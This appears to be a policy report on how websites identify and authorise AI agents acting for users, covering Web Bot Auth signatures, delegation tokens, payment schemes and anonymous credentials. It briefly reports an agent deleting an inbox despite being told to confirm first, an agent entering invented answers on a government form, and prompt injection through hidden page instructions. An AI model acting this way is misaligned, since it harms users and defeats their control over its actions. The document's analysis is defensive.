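Serving automated visitors costs money, and some sites spend a lot on it. The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, reported in *How crawlers impact the operations of the Wikimedia projects* (2025) that the bandwidth it used for pictures and video had grown by 50% since January 2024, largely because programs were collecting images for AI models. Bots made about 35% of page views but at least 65% of the most expensive traffic. People tend to read the same popular pages, and Wikimedia keeps copies of those close to readers. Crawlers also request pages that almost nobody reads, which the main data centres must serve at a higher cost.

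Tech Policy Press' *Cloudflare wades into the battle over AI consent and compensation* attributes slow pages, overage fees and whole archives going offline to bot traffic. It cites a sports site that reportedly received 13 million AI-bot visits a month and 600 human users.

These figures describe bulk crawling and don't show what delegated agents cost. Site owners who cite them against agents are blaming agents for costs that bulk crawlers impose. When an assistant reads a popular Wikipedia article for one person, Wikimedia can serve the page with little computing work. A shop has to do more because it generates search results and baskets afresh for each visitor, but an assistant shopping for one person still creates about as much load as that person would.

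The sites' argument is stronger when an agent visits far more sites than a person would. *Вместо посетителей — счёт за серверы* (Antipov, 2026) recounts an example that Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, gave in November 2026. A person looking for dinner checks two or three restaurants' websites, but an agent could check a thousand, and 999 of those restaurants would serve it without gaining a diner. If a restaurant got 20 bookings a day through agents that all searched this way, it would serve 20,000 visits for those bookings, compared with 60 from people who checked three sites each. If the agents fetched only a 100-kilobyte menu, the traffic would be 2 gigabytes a day, which ordinary hosting can probably handle. If they loaded a 3-megabyte page with all its photographs, it would be 60 gigabytes a day.

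Prince's example is hypothetical, and so is most of the case about agents' load, but agent traffic is growing quickly. Cloudflare told reporters in August 2026 that it had risen by about 1,700% in a year, according to DeveloperZine's *AIエージェント向けのWebと実行環境は、人間向けと何が違うのか* (2026). Prince, whose company sells bot controls, expects bots to make a thousand times as many requests as people within five years. Automated requests overtook human ones in May 2026, more than a year earlier than Cloudflare's last forecast, according to *Cloudflare CEO expects bot traffic to hit 1,000 times human* (Rijo, 2026). Site owners planning next year's capacity therefore have good reason to worry, even though most of the load from agents has not yet been measured.

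### Lost advertising and lost customers

When an agent summarizes an article for a user, the newspaper loses ad views and a reader who might have subscribed or clicked through to another story. Antipov observes that online shops and travel sites stand to gain from agents that bring buyers, so whether the same assistant helps or harms a site can depend on how that site makes money.

Shopping agents can also cost shops advertising revenue. Amazon sells prominent positions in its search results, and an agent that goes straight to the cheapest oat milk skips them. When Amazon disallowed ChatGPT-User in its robots.txt, EMARKETER's *Amazon moves to shut out ChatGPT bots as agentic shopping pressure rises* interpreted the move as protecting ad revenue. PPC Land's *Cloudflare partners with Visa and Mastercard to secure AI agent shopping* says that shops' advertising businesses are heading for $300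 billion by 2030, and that merchants fear losing their relationship with customers and the data it brings. A shop that sees only an agent can't tell which products the shopper looked at and decided against.

Amazon says outside agents should "operate openly and respect service provider decisions", according to Modern Retail's *The Amazon Effect* (2025). That demand is fair, but Amazon was also building competing tools, including Buy For Me, which purchases goods from other companies' websites. Shopify, which PPC Land had listed alongside Amazon as blocking agents, has since opened its network of shops to them, so a large retail business evidently expects to profit from admitting them.

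Lost advertising raises a different policy question from server load, because wasted bandwidth benefits nobody, while a sponsored result that an agent skips costs the shop revenue but often helps the shopper. Pattison and colleagues count this among the main benefits of agents, which could serve the goals users endorse instead of the shop's interest in holding their attention. Users also gain when an agent skips a publisher's ads, but they may lose later if the publisher can no longer afford to produce some articles.

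### Disputed orders and abused accounts

Suppose the grocery shop delivers forty cartons of oat milk and the blind shopper says she asked for four. The agent may have misread the request, the shopper may have misspoken, or a thief may have used her account. The shop can't tell which happened, because it only has a record of an order from a logged-in customer. If the bank reverses the payment, the shop loses the money and perhaps the milk.

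Such cases are central to Cloudflare's *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), a position paper by Bryan Becker that lists 14 problems agents create for sites. By Rijo's reading, nearly all of them fall on websites. They range from disputed purchases and abused passwords to articles read without an ad view. They arise because a remotely hosted agent stands between the site and the user, so the site sees the agent instead of the person. Tools that stop fraud or recognise a loyal customer are designed for people who arrive directly. Agents also work around the clock and in parallel, and they persist where a person would give up, so a queue or a tedious form no longer holds down demand.

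Abuse makes the problem worse, because a thief who tries stolen passwords through a popular cloud agent uses the same IP addresses as the shop's honest customers who use that agent. Becker's remedy starts from the principle that the relationship between user and site, and each party's security duties, should stay in place when an intermediary is involved. Cloudflare wants agents to prove whom they are acting for.

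This argument is strong but contains few numbers. As Rijo points out, the paper gives no figure for current agent traffic, so a shop can't use it to estimate how many of its orders are at risk. The paper deals mainly with agents in the cloud and treats those on a user's own device separately. The banks' caution is easiest to defend, since a mistaken transfer is much harder to undo than a grocery order. But while the banks have cited a security concern, they haven't published a count of losses caused by customers' agents.

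### When the agent gets it wrong

Becker's list concentrates on sites, but agents' mistakes can harm users too. The invented answers in the Milan study went into a form on a government portal. Had the application been real, an official might have had to sort out the false entries, and the applicant might have had to explain them. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI tools, relays a user's account of telling OpenClaw to confirm before acting, then watching it delete the contents of an inbox. The user couldn't stop it from a phone.

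A final check by the user catches some of these errors. Guillaud (2026), in *Qui pilote les agents ?*, describes how a journalist at The Verge had Muse pick clothes from Amazon, then removed the ones she didn't want before approving the order. A sighted person can do that in seconds, but a blind shopper depends on the agent to read the basket back accurately, and the agent may have filled it wrongly in the first place. These cases show that the errors occur, but not how often, or whether agents err more often than a tired person using an inaccessible form.

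### People who never use an agent

Sites that can't tell agents from people may stop trying and block anyone they don't know. sysdesign-wiki's *Cloudflare — Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), a summary of a Cloudflare post, describes this as the likely course if nothing changes. Sites would require an account before showing any content, ending free ad-supported articles and the allowance of three free articles a month. Sites could instead require each visitor's device to verify itself, which could exclude people whose phones or computers are old or unusual.

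Guillaud worries about the opposite response, in which site owners rebuild their sites for agents and make them less welcoming to humans. Both responses are predictions that nobody can measure yet, but either would burden people who had no part in the dispute, including disabled people who have spent years getting a screen reader to work with the web as it is.

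## Signed requests that identify an agent's operator

Sites often block an agent because they can't tell who runs it. The operator can identify itself by signing the agent's requests. To do this, it creates a pair of matching keys, publishes one and keeps the other private. It uses the private key to turn a piece of text into a signature, a string of characters that matches only that text and that key. Anyone with the public key can check the signature, but only the holder of the private key can make a new one.

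Web Bot Auth lets bots sign their web requests. It builds on HTTP Message Signatures, a general method for signing web requests that became a standard, RFC 9421, in 2024. Thibault Meunier of Cloudflare and Sandor Major of Google set out the newest version in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, a draft dated 1 September 2026.

### From making a key to signing a request

An operator starts by generating the two keys. Cloudflare's instructions for operators, *Web Bot Auth*, give a one-line command for this and allow only Ed25519 keys. Meunier and Major allow other types but rule out a secret shared between agent and site, because either of them could then have produced the signature. An operator that wants sites to tell its agents apart should give each agent its own keys.

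Next, the operator lists its public keys in a file called the key directory. The file normally sits at a fixed path on the operator's domain, `/.well-known/http-message-signatures-directory`, and sites fetch it over an encrypted connection that confirms which domain it came from. Sites identify the agent by the file's address, so they will still recognise it if the operator replaces a key. The operator can list the old and new keys together for a while during the change.

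Anyone can copy an operator's public key and host it at their own address, as Jonathan Hoyland pointed out at a meeting in November 2025, according to minutes from the IETF (2025). The copier can't sign requests with the key but might try to register the copied key directory as their own. To expose such copies, Meunier and Major recommend, and Cloudflare requires, that operators also sign the directory and include its domain name in the signed text.

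The agent can now sign. Suppose the blind shopper uses an assistant in a cloud browser, whose operator keeps its keys at agent.example, and asks it to find oat milk. The shop would receive something like this, with the long strings cut short:

```
GET /search?q=oat+milk HTTP/1.1
Host: shop.example
Signature-Agent: sig1="https://agent.example"
Signature-Input: sig1=("@authority" "signature-agent";key="sig1");
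    created=1796119200; expires=1796119260;
    keyid="poqkLG..."; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: sig1=:jdq0Sq...:
```

| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `GET` and `Host` | The page the agent wants and the shop's domain, as in any request |
| `Signature-Agent` | The domain that holds the operator's key directory |
| `Signature-Input` | The signed parts, in brackets, followed by details of the signature |
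| `@authority` | The shop's domain, as a signed part |
| `created`, `expires` | The signature's start and end, in seconds since 1970 (here 10:00 and 10:01 UTC on 1 December 2026) |
| `keyid` | A short code computed from the public key, which tells the shop which key to use |
| `tag` | A label that marks the signature as Web Bot Auth |
| `Signature` | The signature itself |
| `sig1` | A name that ties the three signature lines together |

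The agent has to sign the Signature-Agent line, the signature's parameters, and either the site's domain or the page's full address. It can also sign the path and the method, which shows whether the request fetches a page or submits a form. The signature doesn't cover a form's contents unless the agent also signs a code computed from them. Meunier and Major make that code optional because most bots only fetch pages. The code matters more at a checkout, where an intermediary could change an order from four cartons to forty without invalidating a signature that covers the shop's domain but not the order.

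### Expiry, replay and the site's check

Someone who captures a signed request can replay it (send it again) until it expires. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time of at most 24 hours, while Cloudflare suggests that a minute is often enough. An agent can also include a nonce, a value meant for a single use, so that a site can reject any request that repeats one. To do this, the site has to remember the nonces it has seen, which the draft doesn't require. Cloudflare recommends sending a nonce but doesn't check it.

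To check a signature, the shop, or a company that filters its traffic, reads the three signature lines and looks up the named key in the named directory, downloading the directory if it has no recent copy. It then rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, tests the signature against the public key, and checks that the signature has not expired.

The shop must look up a key by both its `keyid` and its directory's address. If the shop kept all the keys it had seen in one list and searched by `keyid` alone, a scraper could publish a key on its own domain, let the shop store it, and then sign a request with that key while naming OpenAI's directory. The shop would find a matching key and log the visit as OpenAI's.

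### Missing, expired, copied and stolen

Most web requests have no signature. Meunier and Major insist that a site can't conclude anything from this, including that the sender is a bot or is hiding something. The site can ask for a signature or use its existing methods to decide how to handle the request. When a signature fails verification, Cloudflare falls back on its usual bot detection.

A site rejects an expired signature, even if the agent is honest and its clock is slow. It also rejects a signature copied from a request to a different site. If a rival shop captures the oat milk request and sends it to a third shop, the check fails because the signed text names shop.example. But the copy works if the rival sends it to shop.example within the minute. Because the agent signed only the domain, the rival could even attach the signature to a request for a different page there.

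A stolen private key is much worse, since the thief can pass as the operator at every site. The draft has no way to cancel a key, so the operator can only delete it from the directory and wait for sites to refresh their copies. That could take a day with the 24-hour storage period in Meunier and Major's sample directory. They describe short signature lifetimes as the only faster remedy. Short lifetimes help against copied signatures, but a thief with the key can sign new requests.

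Sometimes a site can't finish the check, for instance because the operator's server is down. Meunier and Major want sites to record these requests as "unverified" rather than treat them as forgeries. They also forbid sites from discarding stored keys because of an outage, so that an outage doesn't cut off an operator everywhere at once.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with a private key matching a public key in the operator's directory signed those parts of the request. If the shop knows that agent.example belongs to a particular company, it can conclude that the request came from that company's systems, or from someone who copied a request or stole a key.

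A website that verifies an agent's signature can't conclude that the visit is harmless. A fraudster who tests stolen cards through the same cloud browser as a blind shopper gets an equally valid signature. The signature may not distinguish between a service's customers. Amazon's agent service, Bedrock AgentCore, signs browser traffic with one key for the whole service, though Amazon plans separate keys for each customer, according to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026).

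The signature also doesn't prove that any user agreed to the visit. Meunier and Major exclude user identity, authorisation and delegation from the draft. In one of their examples, Alice's agent signs a request and passes it to a remote browser, which adds its own signature. The two signatures show that the browser forwarded a request carrying the agent's signature, but not that the agent authorised the browser to act for it. Proving that a user consented requires a separate delegation credential.

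The shop also can't tell from the signature whether the user has a disability. That helps users who don't want to disclose one, but it means a site can't use Web Bot Auth to admit assistive agents while refusing others, unless an operator runs a separate agent, with its own key, for disabled people.

### Who signs and who checks in late 2026

ChatGPT agent signs its requests, as do the cloud browsers from Browserbase, Anchor Browser and Cloudflare. Google began listing Google-Agent among its bots in March 2026, but it signs only some of the agent's requests and calls the signing system experimental. It advises sites to keep checking IP addresses by default and to treat signatures as an extra. Rijo also reports that Vercel, Shopify and the login company Stytch have added support, and that Visa and Mastercard built their agent payment schemes on the same foundation.

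Cloudflare checks signatures across its network, which makes it the most important verifier. A site can check signatures itself, but in most deployments a company that handles traffic before it reaches the site does the check, since that company can fetch an operator's keys once for all its customers. It is unclear how many sites outside Cloudflare's network check signatures.

Signers and checkers don't yet agree on the format. In their draft, Meunier and Major now require the labelled form of the Signature-Agent line, with `sig1=` before the address, as in the oat milk request. Cloudflare, in instructions dated 27 August 2026, five days before the draft, rejects that form and accepts only a bare address in quotation marks. An operator that followed the draft exactly would have failed the check Cloudflare then described. The mismatch is probably temporary, but a large operator can assign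 an engineer to track such changes more easily than a two-person firm can.

### The draft's progress at the IETF

Web Bot Auth is still a draft. Cloudflare proposed it in May 2025, and the IETF approved a working group that October. *WG Action*, the notice announcing the group, describes operators who want to prove that their bots belong to a particular company or product. At the November meeting where Hoyland raised the copying problem, Eric Rescorla, Martin Thomson and Brian Campbell objected to the documents and asked the group to define the problem and the use cases first. Campbell also suggested that an existing method, in which the client proves its identity while setting up the encrypted connection, would require fewer resources.

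Under its first timetable, which the IETF published with its charter, the working group was to send a specification to the Internet Engineering Steering Group, which approves standards, in April 2026. Instead, the group adopted its first document on 1 September, when, as Rijo points out, operators had already been using the protocol for about ten months. Adoption means that the group has agreed to work on the text, but members still have to settle a final version and send it for approval. The current draft expires on 5 March 2027 unless they replace it.

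*Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) proposes a competing system that would let a site distinguish wanted from unwanted bots without tying a request to a specific sender. The agenda for the group's July meeting gave the two proposals 40 minutes each (IETF, 2026).

### How Cloudflare decides which agents to recognise

Cloudflare keeps a directory of bots it has vetted, which its customers can use in their rules. In August 2025 it added a category called signed agents, for agents that many users direct and whose operator signs the requests. Besides the cloud agents already named, the first group included Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block, according to Lee. On 1 July 2026 Cloudflare merged the category into its main list of verified bots. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* now labels each entry "direct" if a single operator controls it or "intermediary"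 if many users can direct it. The shopper's cloud assistant would be an intermediary, and a site can tell from the label that trusting the operator doesn't mean trusting every user.

A bot that applies for Cloudflare's list can identify itself with either a signature or a published set of IP addresses. It must also keep to a reasonable rate of requests and obey robots.txt. Whether robots.txt covers visits that a user requested is disputed, but Cloudflare's policy is that it does for listed agents. An operator that shares OpenAI's view that the rules may not apply to such visits could therefore lose its listing.

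Cloudflare has vetted listed bots continuously since October 2026. *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (Cloudflare, 2026) announced a system that keeps checking whether they follow robots.txt and slow down when a site signals that they are sending too many requests. This is sensible because a bot with a valid signature can still overload a shop's website. Cloudflare removes bots that break the rules, and may withdraw verified status from everything an organisation runs if the organisation breaks them repeatedly.

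### The gatekeeper objection

If sites admit only the agents on an approved list, whoever keeps the list decides which agents can use those sites. Balázs Nemethi made this objection for Agent Community in August 2025, before the IETF had formed its working group. He considers signatures the right foundation but objects that Cloudflare sets the policy, vets the applicants, checks the signatures and supplies the statistics, so new and specialised agents start at a disadvantage. He says vetting makes commercial sense for Cloudflare, because large customers will pay for a list they can trust, but he sees it as gatekeeping for everyone else.

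Part of the complaint may be out of date. Nemethi objected to a minimum traffic volume, and an early 2025 version of Cloudflare's *Verified Bots Policy* did require more than 1,000 requests a day across multiple domains. A fetcher with 50 users who each asked for ten pages a day would have made 500 requests, too few to qualify. The current rules list no minimum. Applications are also easier to follow, since operators can now track and edit them, as Cloudflare's *BotBase for Operators* (2026) explains.

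Cloudflare's *Verified bots* says that the dashboard doesn't show why Cloudflare rejected a bot and that applicants must ask customer support. When Cloudflare removed Perplexity from the list in 2025, the decision applied to every customer that relied on the list. Even if Cloudflare was right about Perplexity's conduct, it both investigated the conduct and decided the outcome. A small developer in the same position would find it much harder to contest the decision in public.

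The IETF anticipated the problem in the working group's charter, which directs the group to address effects on the openness of the web and to take care to "avoid architectural bottlenecks". Cloudflare also accepts the principle. In *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), it writes of a related system for anonymous credentials that "No single gatekeeper should control participation."

### Is it enough to publish a key?

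Defenders of Web Bot Auth can reply that nobody needs Cloudflare's permission to use it. Meunier and Major designed it to work between an agent and a site that have never dealt with each other. The two-person firm that builds an agent for people with tremors needs a domain, a small file and some code. A companion draft, IETF's *Registry and Signature Agent card* (2026), describes a format for lists of signing agents, and anyone can host such a list. A disability organisation could publish a list of assistive agents it had tested, and shops could admit those agents even without Cloudflare's approval.

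This is a good answer to the charge that the protocol itself has a gatekeeper, but a much weaker account of how agents get into sites today. Cloudflare tells operators to register their keys before they start signing, and its test page returns an error for a correctly formatted request with an unknown key. At a site behind Cloudflare, the small firm's signature therefore won't earn it verified status until Cloudflare approves its application. A site can verify signatures itself after asking Cloudflare to switch off its check, but sites with their own engineers are the most likely to do this.

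Even a site that checks every signature itself has little reason to trust a signer it doesn't know. Domains are cheap and keys are free, so a blocked scraper can return under a new name within minutes. Meunier and Major acknowledge this and say they designed the protocol for honest agents that want sites to recognise them. A new agent needs someone to vouch for it or a record of good behaviour. The shop could let an unknown signer load as many pages as one customer would, then raise the limit if the signer caused no trouble. This seems the fairest use of a signature, because a small agent could build a record without joining anyone's list. But it takes more effort than accepting Cloudflare's list, so many small shops probably won't do it.

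Approval doesn't guarantee access either. Cloudflare gives its own signed cloud browser the lowest bot score, 1, so a site that blocks low scores will block it unless the rule makes an exception. Manus was also in Cloudflare's directory, but Wang and colleagues' test site still blocked it. Browserbase compares its signed identity to a passport, whose usefulness depends on how many partners accept it. Some refusals have nothing to do with identity. Amazon knew whose agent Muse was when it blocked it, so a signature would only have made the block more precise.

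### Agents on a user's own device

Signing suits a cloud browser, whose operator can guard the private key on its own servers. Signing is harder for the blind shopper's assistant, which runs in an ordinary browser at home. If its maker put the same private key on every customer's computer, someone would soon extract it, and scrapers could then sign as the assistant. If each computer had its own key and directory, the signature would identify the shopper's household to every site. Meunier and Major warn that sites could use a key tied to one person for tracking, and they recommend keys that represent a company or a role. The maker's servers could instead sign each request, but the maker would then learn which sites the shopper visits.

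People who run open-source agents for themselves face the same choice, but their signatures would identify them personally instead of a company. To sign requests, they also need a domain and a server that stays online, which is a lot to ask of someone who installed an agent because websites were hard to use.

Cloudflare makes a similar distinction. In its April 2026 post, it describes signatures as suitable for large platforms that don't mind being identified. It groups assistants that run on people's own devices with human visitors, who need anonymity, and favours anonymous credentials such as Privacy Pass for them. In Privacy Pass, an issuer gives the browser tokens after a check, such as a solved challenge, and the browser presents them to other sites. A site can verify that a token came from an issuer it trusts, but can't link it to the user's earlier visits.

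This would protect the shopper's privacy better than a personal key, but it moves the gatekeeper problem to the issuers. Cloudflare concedes that new issuers struggle to emerge, because sites can't report back on whether an issuer's tokens went to well-behaved visitors. Its next attempt, a protocol called PACT, has support from Google, Shopify and browser makers. Montti (2026) was already calling it gatekeeping in June, in *Google And Shopify Back Cloudflare’s AI Bot Gatekeeping Initiative*. Cloudflare proposes judging such systems by whether anyone, anywhere, can build their own device or browser and still reach the web. Web Bot Auth passes this test as long as sites keep admitting unsigned visitors on reasonable terms. If sites start refusing everyone without a recognised signature, they will shut out both self-built agents and ordinary browsers.

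## Proof that a user authorised the agent

Web Bot Auth can show a railway's website whose software is visiting, but not that a passenger asked for a ticket. To prove that, the agent needs a delegation credential, a verifiable statement that a user has authorised it to do certain things. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) want a site to be able to verify that a visitor is an AI agent, that it acts for a specific user, and that it has permission for the action it is attempting.

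Users already have cruder ways to give an agent authority. They can hand over a password, which lets the agent do everything they can do, or type a card number into its instructions and ask it to keep to a budget. South and colleagues object that this budget depends on the AI behaving reliably, and the site isn't told about it. An attacker can also hide instructions in a page that the agent reads (prompt injection). Sweeney (2026) warns in *Credential Delegation for AI Agents* that a compromised prompt can make an agent misuse any credential it holds. The limits on an agent's authority therefore have to be set somewhere the prompt can't change them.

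### From a login to a delegation token

South and colleagues extend two systems that websites already use. OAuth 2.0 lets a user give one service limited access to another, as when a calendar app reads flight times from an airline account. OpenID Connect adds logins. A company called the OpenID provider checks who the user is and issues an ID token, a signed piece of data about the user that other sites can verify. People use this system when they log in to a shop with their Google account. For agents, it would work as follows:

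1. The user logs in to the OpenID provider and gets an ordinary ID token.
2. The user registers the agent with the provider. The agent gets its own token, which contains a unique identifier and can also describe what the agent can and can't do. A company that makes agents could handle this step in the background.
3. The user signs a delegation token. It refers to the other two tokens, so nobody can attach it to a different user or agent. It also gives the scope (what the agent may do), an expiry time, and an address where sites can check whether the user has revoked it.
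4. The agent presents the tokens to a site, which verifies them with the provider before it allows the action.

An agent's description of itself can prevent mistakes unrelated to fraud. South and colleagues imagine a doctor whose agent logs in to a medical portal with the doctor's password. The agent can only read text, so it misses a video assessment and recommends a diagnosis without it. If the agent's token had been marked "text only", the portal could have prompted a person to watch the video.

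The scheme is harder to use on the open web than in a calendar app, because the app and the airline have usually set up their connection in advance. An IETF draft on agents that work across organisations notes that existing OAuth methods assume a single domain or an earlier relationship between the parties. A shopper's agent may visit a shop that does not know the agent or its provider.

### One train ticket under 60 euros

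Suppose the blind shopper tells an assistant, at 10:00 on 1 December 2026, to buy one train ticket from Cologne to Brussels for under 60 euros today. The railway's computer needs rules it can check, but "today" could mean the day of the purchase, the day of the journey or both. South and colleagues consider plain language too imprecise to enforce by itself. They would have a language model translate the request into structured rules for the user to review, correct and approve. The assistant would have to read the rules aloud to this shopper.

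If the shopper meant both, a much simplified credential could look like this:

```
user:       ID token 7f3a... from login.example
agent:      agent token c91e...
seller:     rail.example
action:     buy a ticket, Cologne to Brussels
travel on:  2026-12-01
quantity:   1
total:      less than 60.00 EUR
uses:       1
expires:    2026-12-01, end of day
revocation: login.example/revoked/48213
signature:  (made with the user's key)
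```

Ordinary OAuth permissions are rarely this precise. Auth0, which sells login software, says developers typically define them for a whole resource, such as permission to change billing records, even when the agent only needs to issue refunds under 50 dollars. For the railway, this might mean permission to buy any number of tickets.

When the agent places an order, the site checks that the signatures are valid, that the tokens refer to each other, and that the credential names rail.example as the seller. It confirms that the credential hasn't expired and that the shopper hasn't revoked it. Then it compares the order with the limits.

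| What the agent tries | What the site does |
|---|---|
| One ticket for 48 euros at 10:20 | Sells it and records the credential as used |
| A second ticket for 48 euros at 11:00 | Refuses, because the agent has used the credential |
| Two tickets for 29 euros each in one order | Refuses, because the quantity is two, although the total is only 58 euros |
| One ticket for 58 euros with a 3-euro booking fee | Refuses, because the total is 61 euros |
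| One ticket the next morning | Refuses, because the credential has expired |

The railway needs its own records to refuse the second purchase at 11:00, because buying a ticket doesn't alter the signed credential, and the agent still holds a copy that looks valid. A per-transaction price limit wouldn't stop the second purchase either. The sample request in IETF's *Agent Operation Authorization* (2026), a draft for a similar system, allows any transaction of up to 50, so two transactions of 50 would each satisfy the rule.

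If the shopper had allowed any seller, the agent could buy one ticket from the railway and another from a travel agency, and each seller would see the credential as unused. To prevent this, the sellers need a shared record, kept by the OpenID provider or the bank, or the bank could issue a card number that works only once. The same problem arises when agents pass work to other agents. The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, lists seven properties of good delegation, including that people can share part of a permission and pass on one they have received. But if the shopper's agent gives copies of its credential to two booking agents so that they can search faster, both may buy a ticket.

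The shopper can stop the 10:20 purchase by revoking the credential at 10:10, if the railway checks the revocation address at the time of sale. Revoking it at 10:30 would be too late, and the shopper would need a refund. Expiry is more dependable because the site needs only a clock to check it.

The railway can also see from the credential how much the shopper is willing to pay. A seller that adjusts its prices could use that limit to charge 59 euros for a 48-euro ticket. The agent should therefore get a price before it presents the credential.

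If the cheapest ticket costs 62 euros, the agent can ask the shopper to approve a new limit. South and colleagues favour such requests for unusual or risky actions but warn of prompt fatigue, in which users who get too many requests approve them without reading. The fatigue could be worse for someone who has to listen to every request.

There is no common format yet for proving that a user authorised an agent. The IETF's OAuth group changed its charter in June 2026 to cover agents acting for users, and Sweeney counts several dozen individual drafts on agent identity or delegation. Until most railways accept the same kind of credential, the shopper's assistant will probably keep using a saved password.

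### Cloudflare's November 2026 proposals

Cloudflare approaches delegation from the site's side. Bryan Becker's position paper bases its remedy on the "Intermediation Principle", under which an intermediary shouldn't change the "business relationship" between users and sites or anyone's security responsibilities. According to Rijo, this means a site should be able to recognise, serve and hold accountable users who come through an agent, just as it would users who come directly. The site should also be able to hold the agent and its operator accountable, since an agent can do things that no user could.

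The principle could help disabled users more than Cloudflare's emphasis on sites' costs suggests. A railway that sells tickets to people who visit directly has to explain why it won't sell one to the same person through an agent. But "business relationship" is vague. A shop could argue that its relationship with customers includes showing them sponsored products, and that an agent that skips those products breaks the principle.

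Becker also proposes a four-level scale of user identity. Several levels make sense because sites need to know different amounts about their visitors. A recipe site might only need to know that a visitor hasn't made too many requests, while a bank has to know whose money it is moving. A single standard strict enough for the bank would make people identify themselves to read a recipe.

Cloudflare already offers Hashed User IDs, which are codes it computes from the username a person enters when logging in. Each code is easy to compute but hard to reverse, and it differs from site to site. The same email address might become `e41b...` at the grocery shop and `07fa...` at the railway. The shop can block one abusive customer's code without blocking the agent.

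Cloudflare's *Account Abuse Protection* describes the feature as optional and, for now, available only to enterprise customers that buy its bot-management service. The feature helps against abuse but doesn't prove that the user authorised the agent. The code shows which account an agent logged in to, and a thief with the shopper's password would produce the same code as the shopper's own assistant. The code also doesn't include any limits on what the agent may do, so the railway wouldn't know that the shopper wanted one ticket.

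Cloudflare has announced a Trusted Agent Delegation coalition to work on proof of delegation and to take that work to the IETF. Rijo notes that Cloudflare hasn't named the members. Who they are matters because a coalition of large agent companies and large shops could easily settle on a system that works well for Muse but badly for an agent used by a few hundred people with tremors.

### Who signs in the payment schemes

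Payment companies have a head start, since they already know their customers and already decide who bears the loss when a payment goes wrong. Visa developed its Trusted Agent Protocol with Cloudflare on top of Web Bot Auth, as MEA Tech Watch's *Cloudflare Collaborates with Leading Payments Companies to Secure and Enable Agentic Commerce* (2025) reports. Mastercard and Google launched their own schemes the same year. The three differ in whose signature or approval the shop relies on:

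| Scheme | Who signs or issues what | What the shop learns |
|---|---|---|
| Visa Trusted Agent Protocol | The agent's operator signs the requests, and Visa vouches for the agent | An agent that Visa trusts is browsing or paying for a customer |
| Mastercard Agent Pay | The operator signs the requests, and Mastercard issues a token that replaces the card number | A registered agent is paying with a card whose owner has allowed it |
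| Google's Agent Payments Protocol | The shop signs the basket, and the user signs either that basket or a set of limits for later purchases | The user approved this order, or orders within these limits |

Google's scheme is closest to the train ticket credential. A user who won't be present for the purchase signs an "intent mandate", which can include a maximum price and a deadline. In Visa's scheme, the shop mainly relies on the operator's account of what the user wants. That may be enough for a small purchase, since Visa can exclude an operator that misbehaves.

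In a dispute, it matters whether the operator or the user signed the order. If a blind shopper asks for four cartons of oat milk and receives forty, the operator's signature shows only that its agent ordered forty. A basket signed by the shopper shows that the shopper's device approved forty, but not that the shopper knew the number. If the agent read out "four" while the device signed "forty", the record would favour the shop even though the shopper had done nothing wrong. Blind users therefore need software, independent of the agent, that reads out the text their device is about to sign before they approve it.

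Payment schemes don't help an agent that isn't buying anything. The shopper may also want the agent to read a timetable, cancel a subscription or fill in a government form, and a card network has no reason to vouch for the agent when it does these things.

### Permission without a name

For many visits, the site doesn't need to know who the user is. A railway that publishes its timetable to everyone may only want to stop one visitor from loading it ten thousand times. Anonymous credentials such as Privacy Pass let an agent prove that it is within a request limit without revealing who its user is.

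They rely on blind signatures, in which an issuer signs a token without seeing it. In an example with small numbers, all results are remainders after division by 33, the issuer's public key is 3, and its private key is 7.

- The browser picks a token, 5, and a random number, 2. It hides the token by computing 5 × 2³ = 40, which leaves 7, and sends 7 to the issuer.
- The issuer signs by raising 7 to the power of its private key. 7⁷ leaves 28, which it returns.
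- The browser divides by its random number to get 14, which is the issuer's signature on 5.
- The railway raises 14 to the power of the public key. 14³ = 2,744, which leaves 5, so the signature is valid.

The issuer saw only 7 and 28, while the railway sees 5 and 14. Even if they share their records, they can't connect the two visits, because a different token combined with a different random number could also have produced the 7. Real systems use numbers hundreds of digits long so nobody can work out the private key.

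The number of tokens sets the limit. If an issuer gives each user 20 tokens a day and the railway accepts each token once, a user's agent can load 20 pages a day. Cloudflare proposes using anonymous credentials to limit or block a single abusive user of an agent platform. For example, a site can return a new token after an ordinary visit and withhold it after an abusive one. The abuser eventually runs out of tokens without the site learning who they are.

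A bank could in principle issue a token that meant "one purchase under 60 euros today". The railway would accept it once, without learning which of the bank's customers had sent it. The limit would have to be a common one, because if only one customer had asked for a token for tickets under 57.40 euros to Brussels, the limit would identify that customer. A card payment or a name on the ticket would also identify the customer, so anonymous tokens are more useful for searching than for buying.

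Cloudflare, Mozilla, Google and Microsoft are developing Private Access Control Tokens (PACT), according to *Cloudflare teams up with Chrome, Firefox, and Edge* (Constantin, 2026). A site that knows a person well, for example from years of purchases, would issue anonymous tokens that the person's browser can present to other sites. The announcement, which Pipeline published, describes the tokens as proof that a human is in the loop. According to SecurityBrief, PACT should also help sites recognise authorised agents, and the companies plan to submit it for standardisation.

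A token of this kind proves less than South and colleagues ask for. It suggests that a real person is behind the agent, but not that the person approved a particular purchase. Montti asks who will define "personhood" and how much control Cloudflare will gain. People who are new to the internet, or who shop only through a carer's account, may have no site that can vouch for them.

The requirements could also grow. PC Gamer's *Increasingly the distinction between bots and humans is moot* quotes Cloudflare's warning that "Once the infrastructure exists to verify anonymous proofs, what gets proven can expand." Sites might first ask for proof of a solved challenge and later require a Google account.

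According to sysdesign-wiki, Cloudflare says a system for limiting requests can be decentralised, anonymous or accountable, but only two of the three at once. If anyone can issue tokens and nobody can trace them, a scraper can issue itself a million tokens. Privacy Pass keeps anonymity and accountability by relying on issuers that sites trust. Web Bot Auth lets anyone create a key, but it identifies the operator.

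### Tracking users across sites

A delegation token could make tracking easier. If the shopper's assistant presents the same ID token to a grocery shop, a pharmacy and a railway, the three can match their records without cookies. OpenID Connect lets a provider give each site a different identifier for the same user, which prevents simple matching. But when a site checks a token with the provider, the provider learns that the shopper's agent visited that site.

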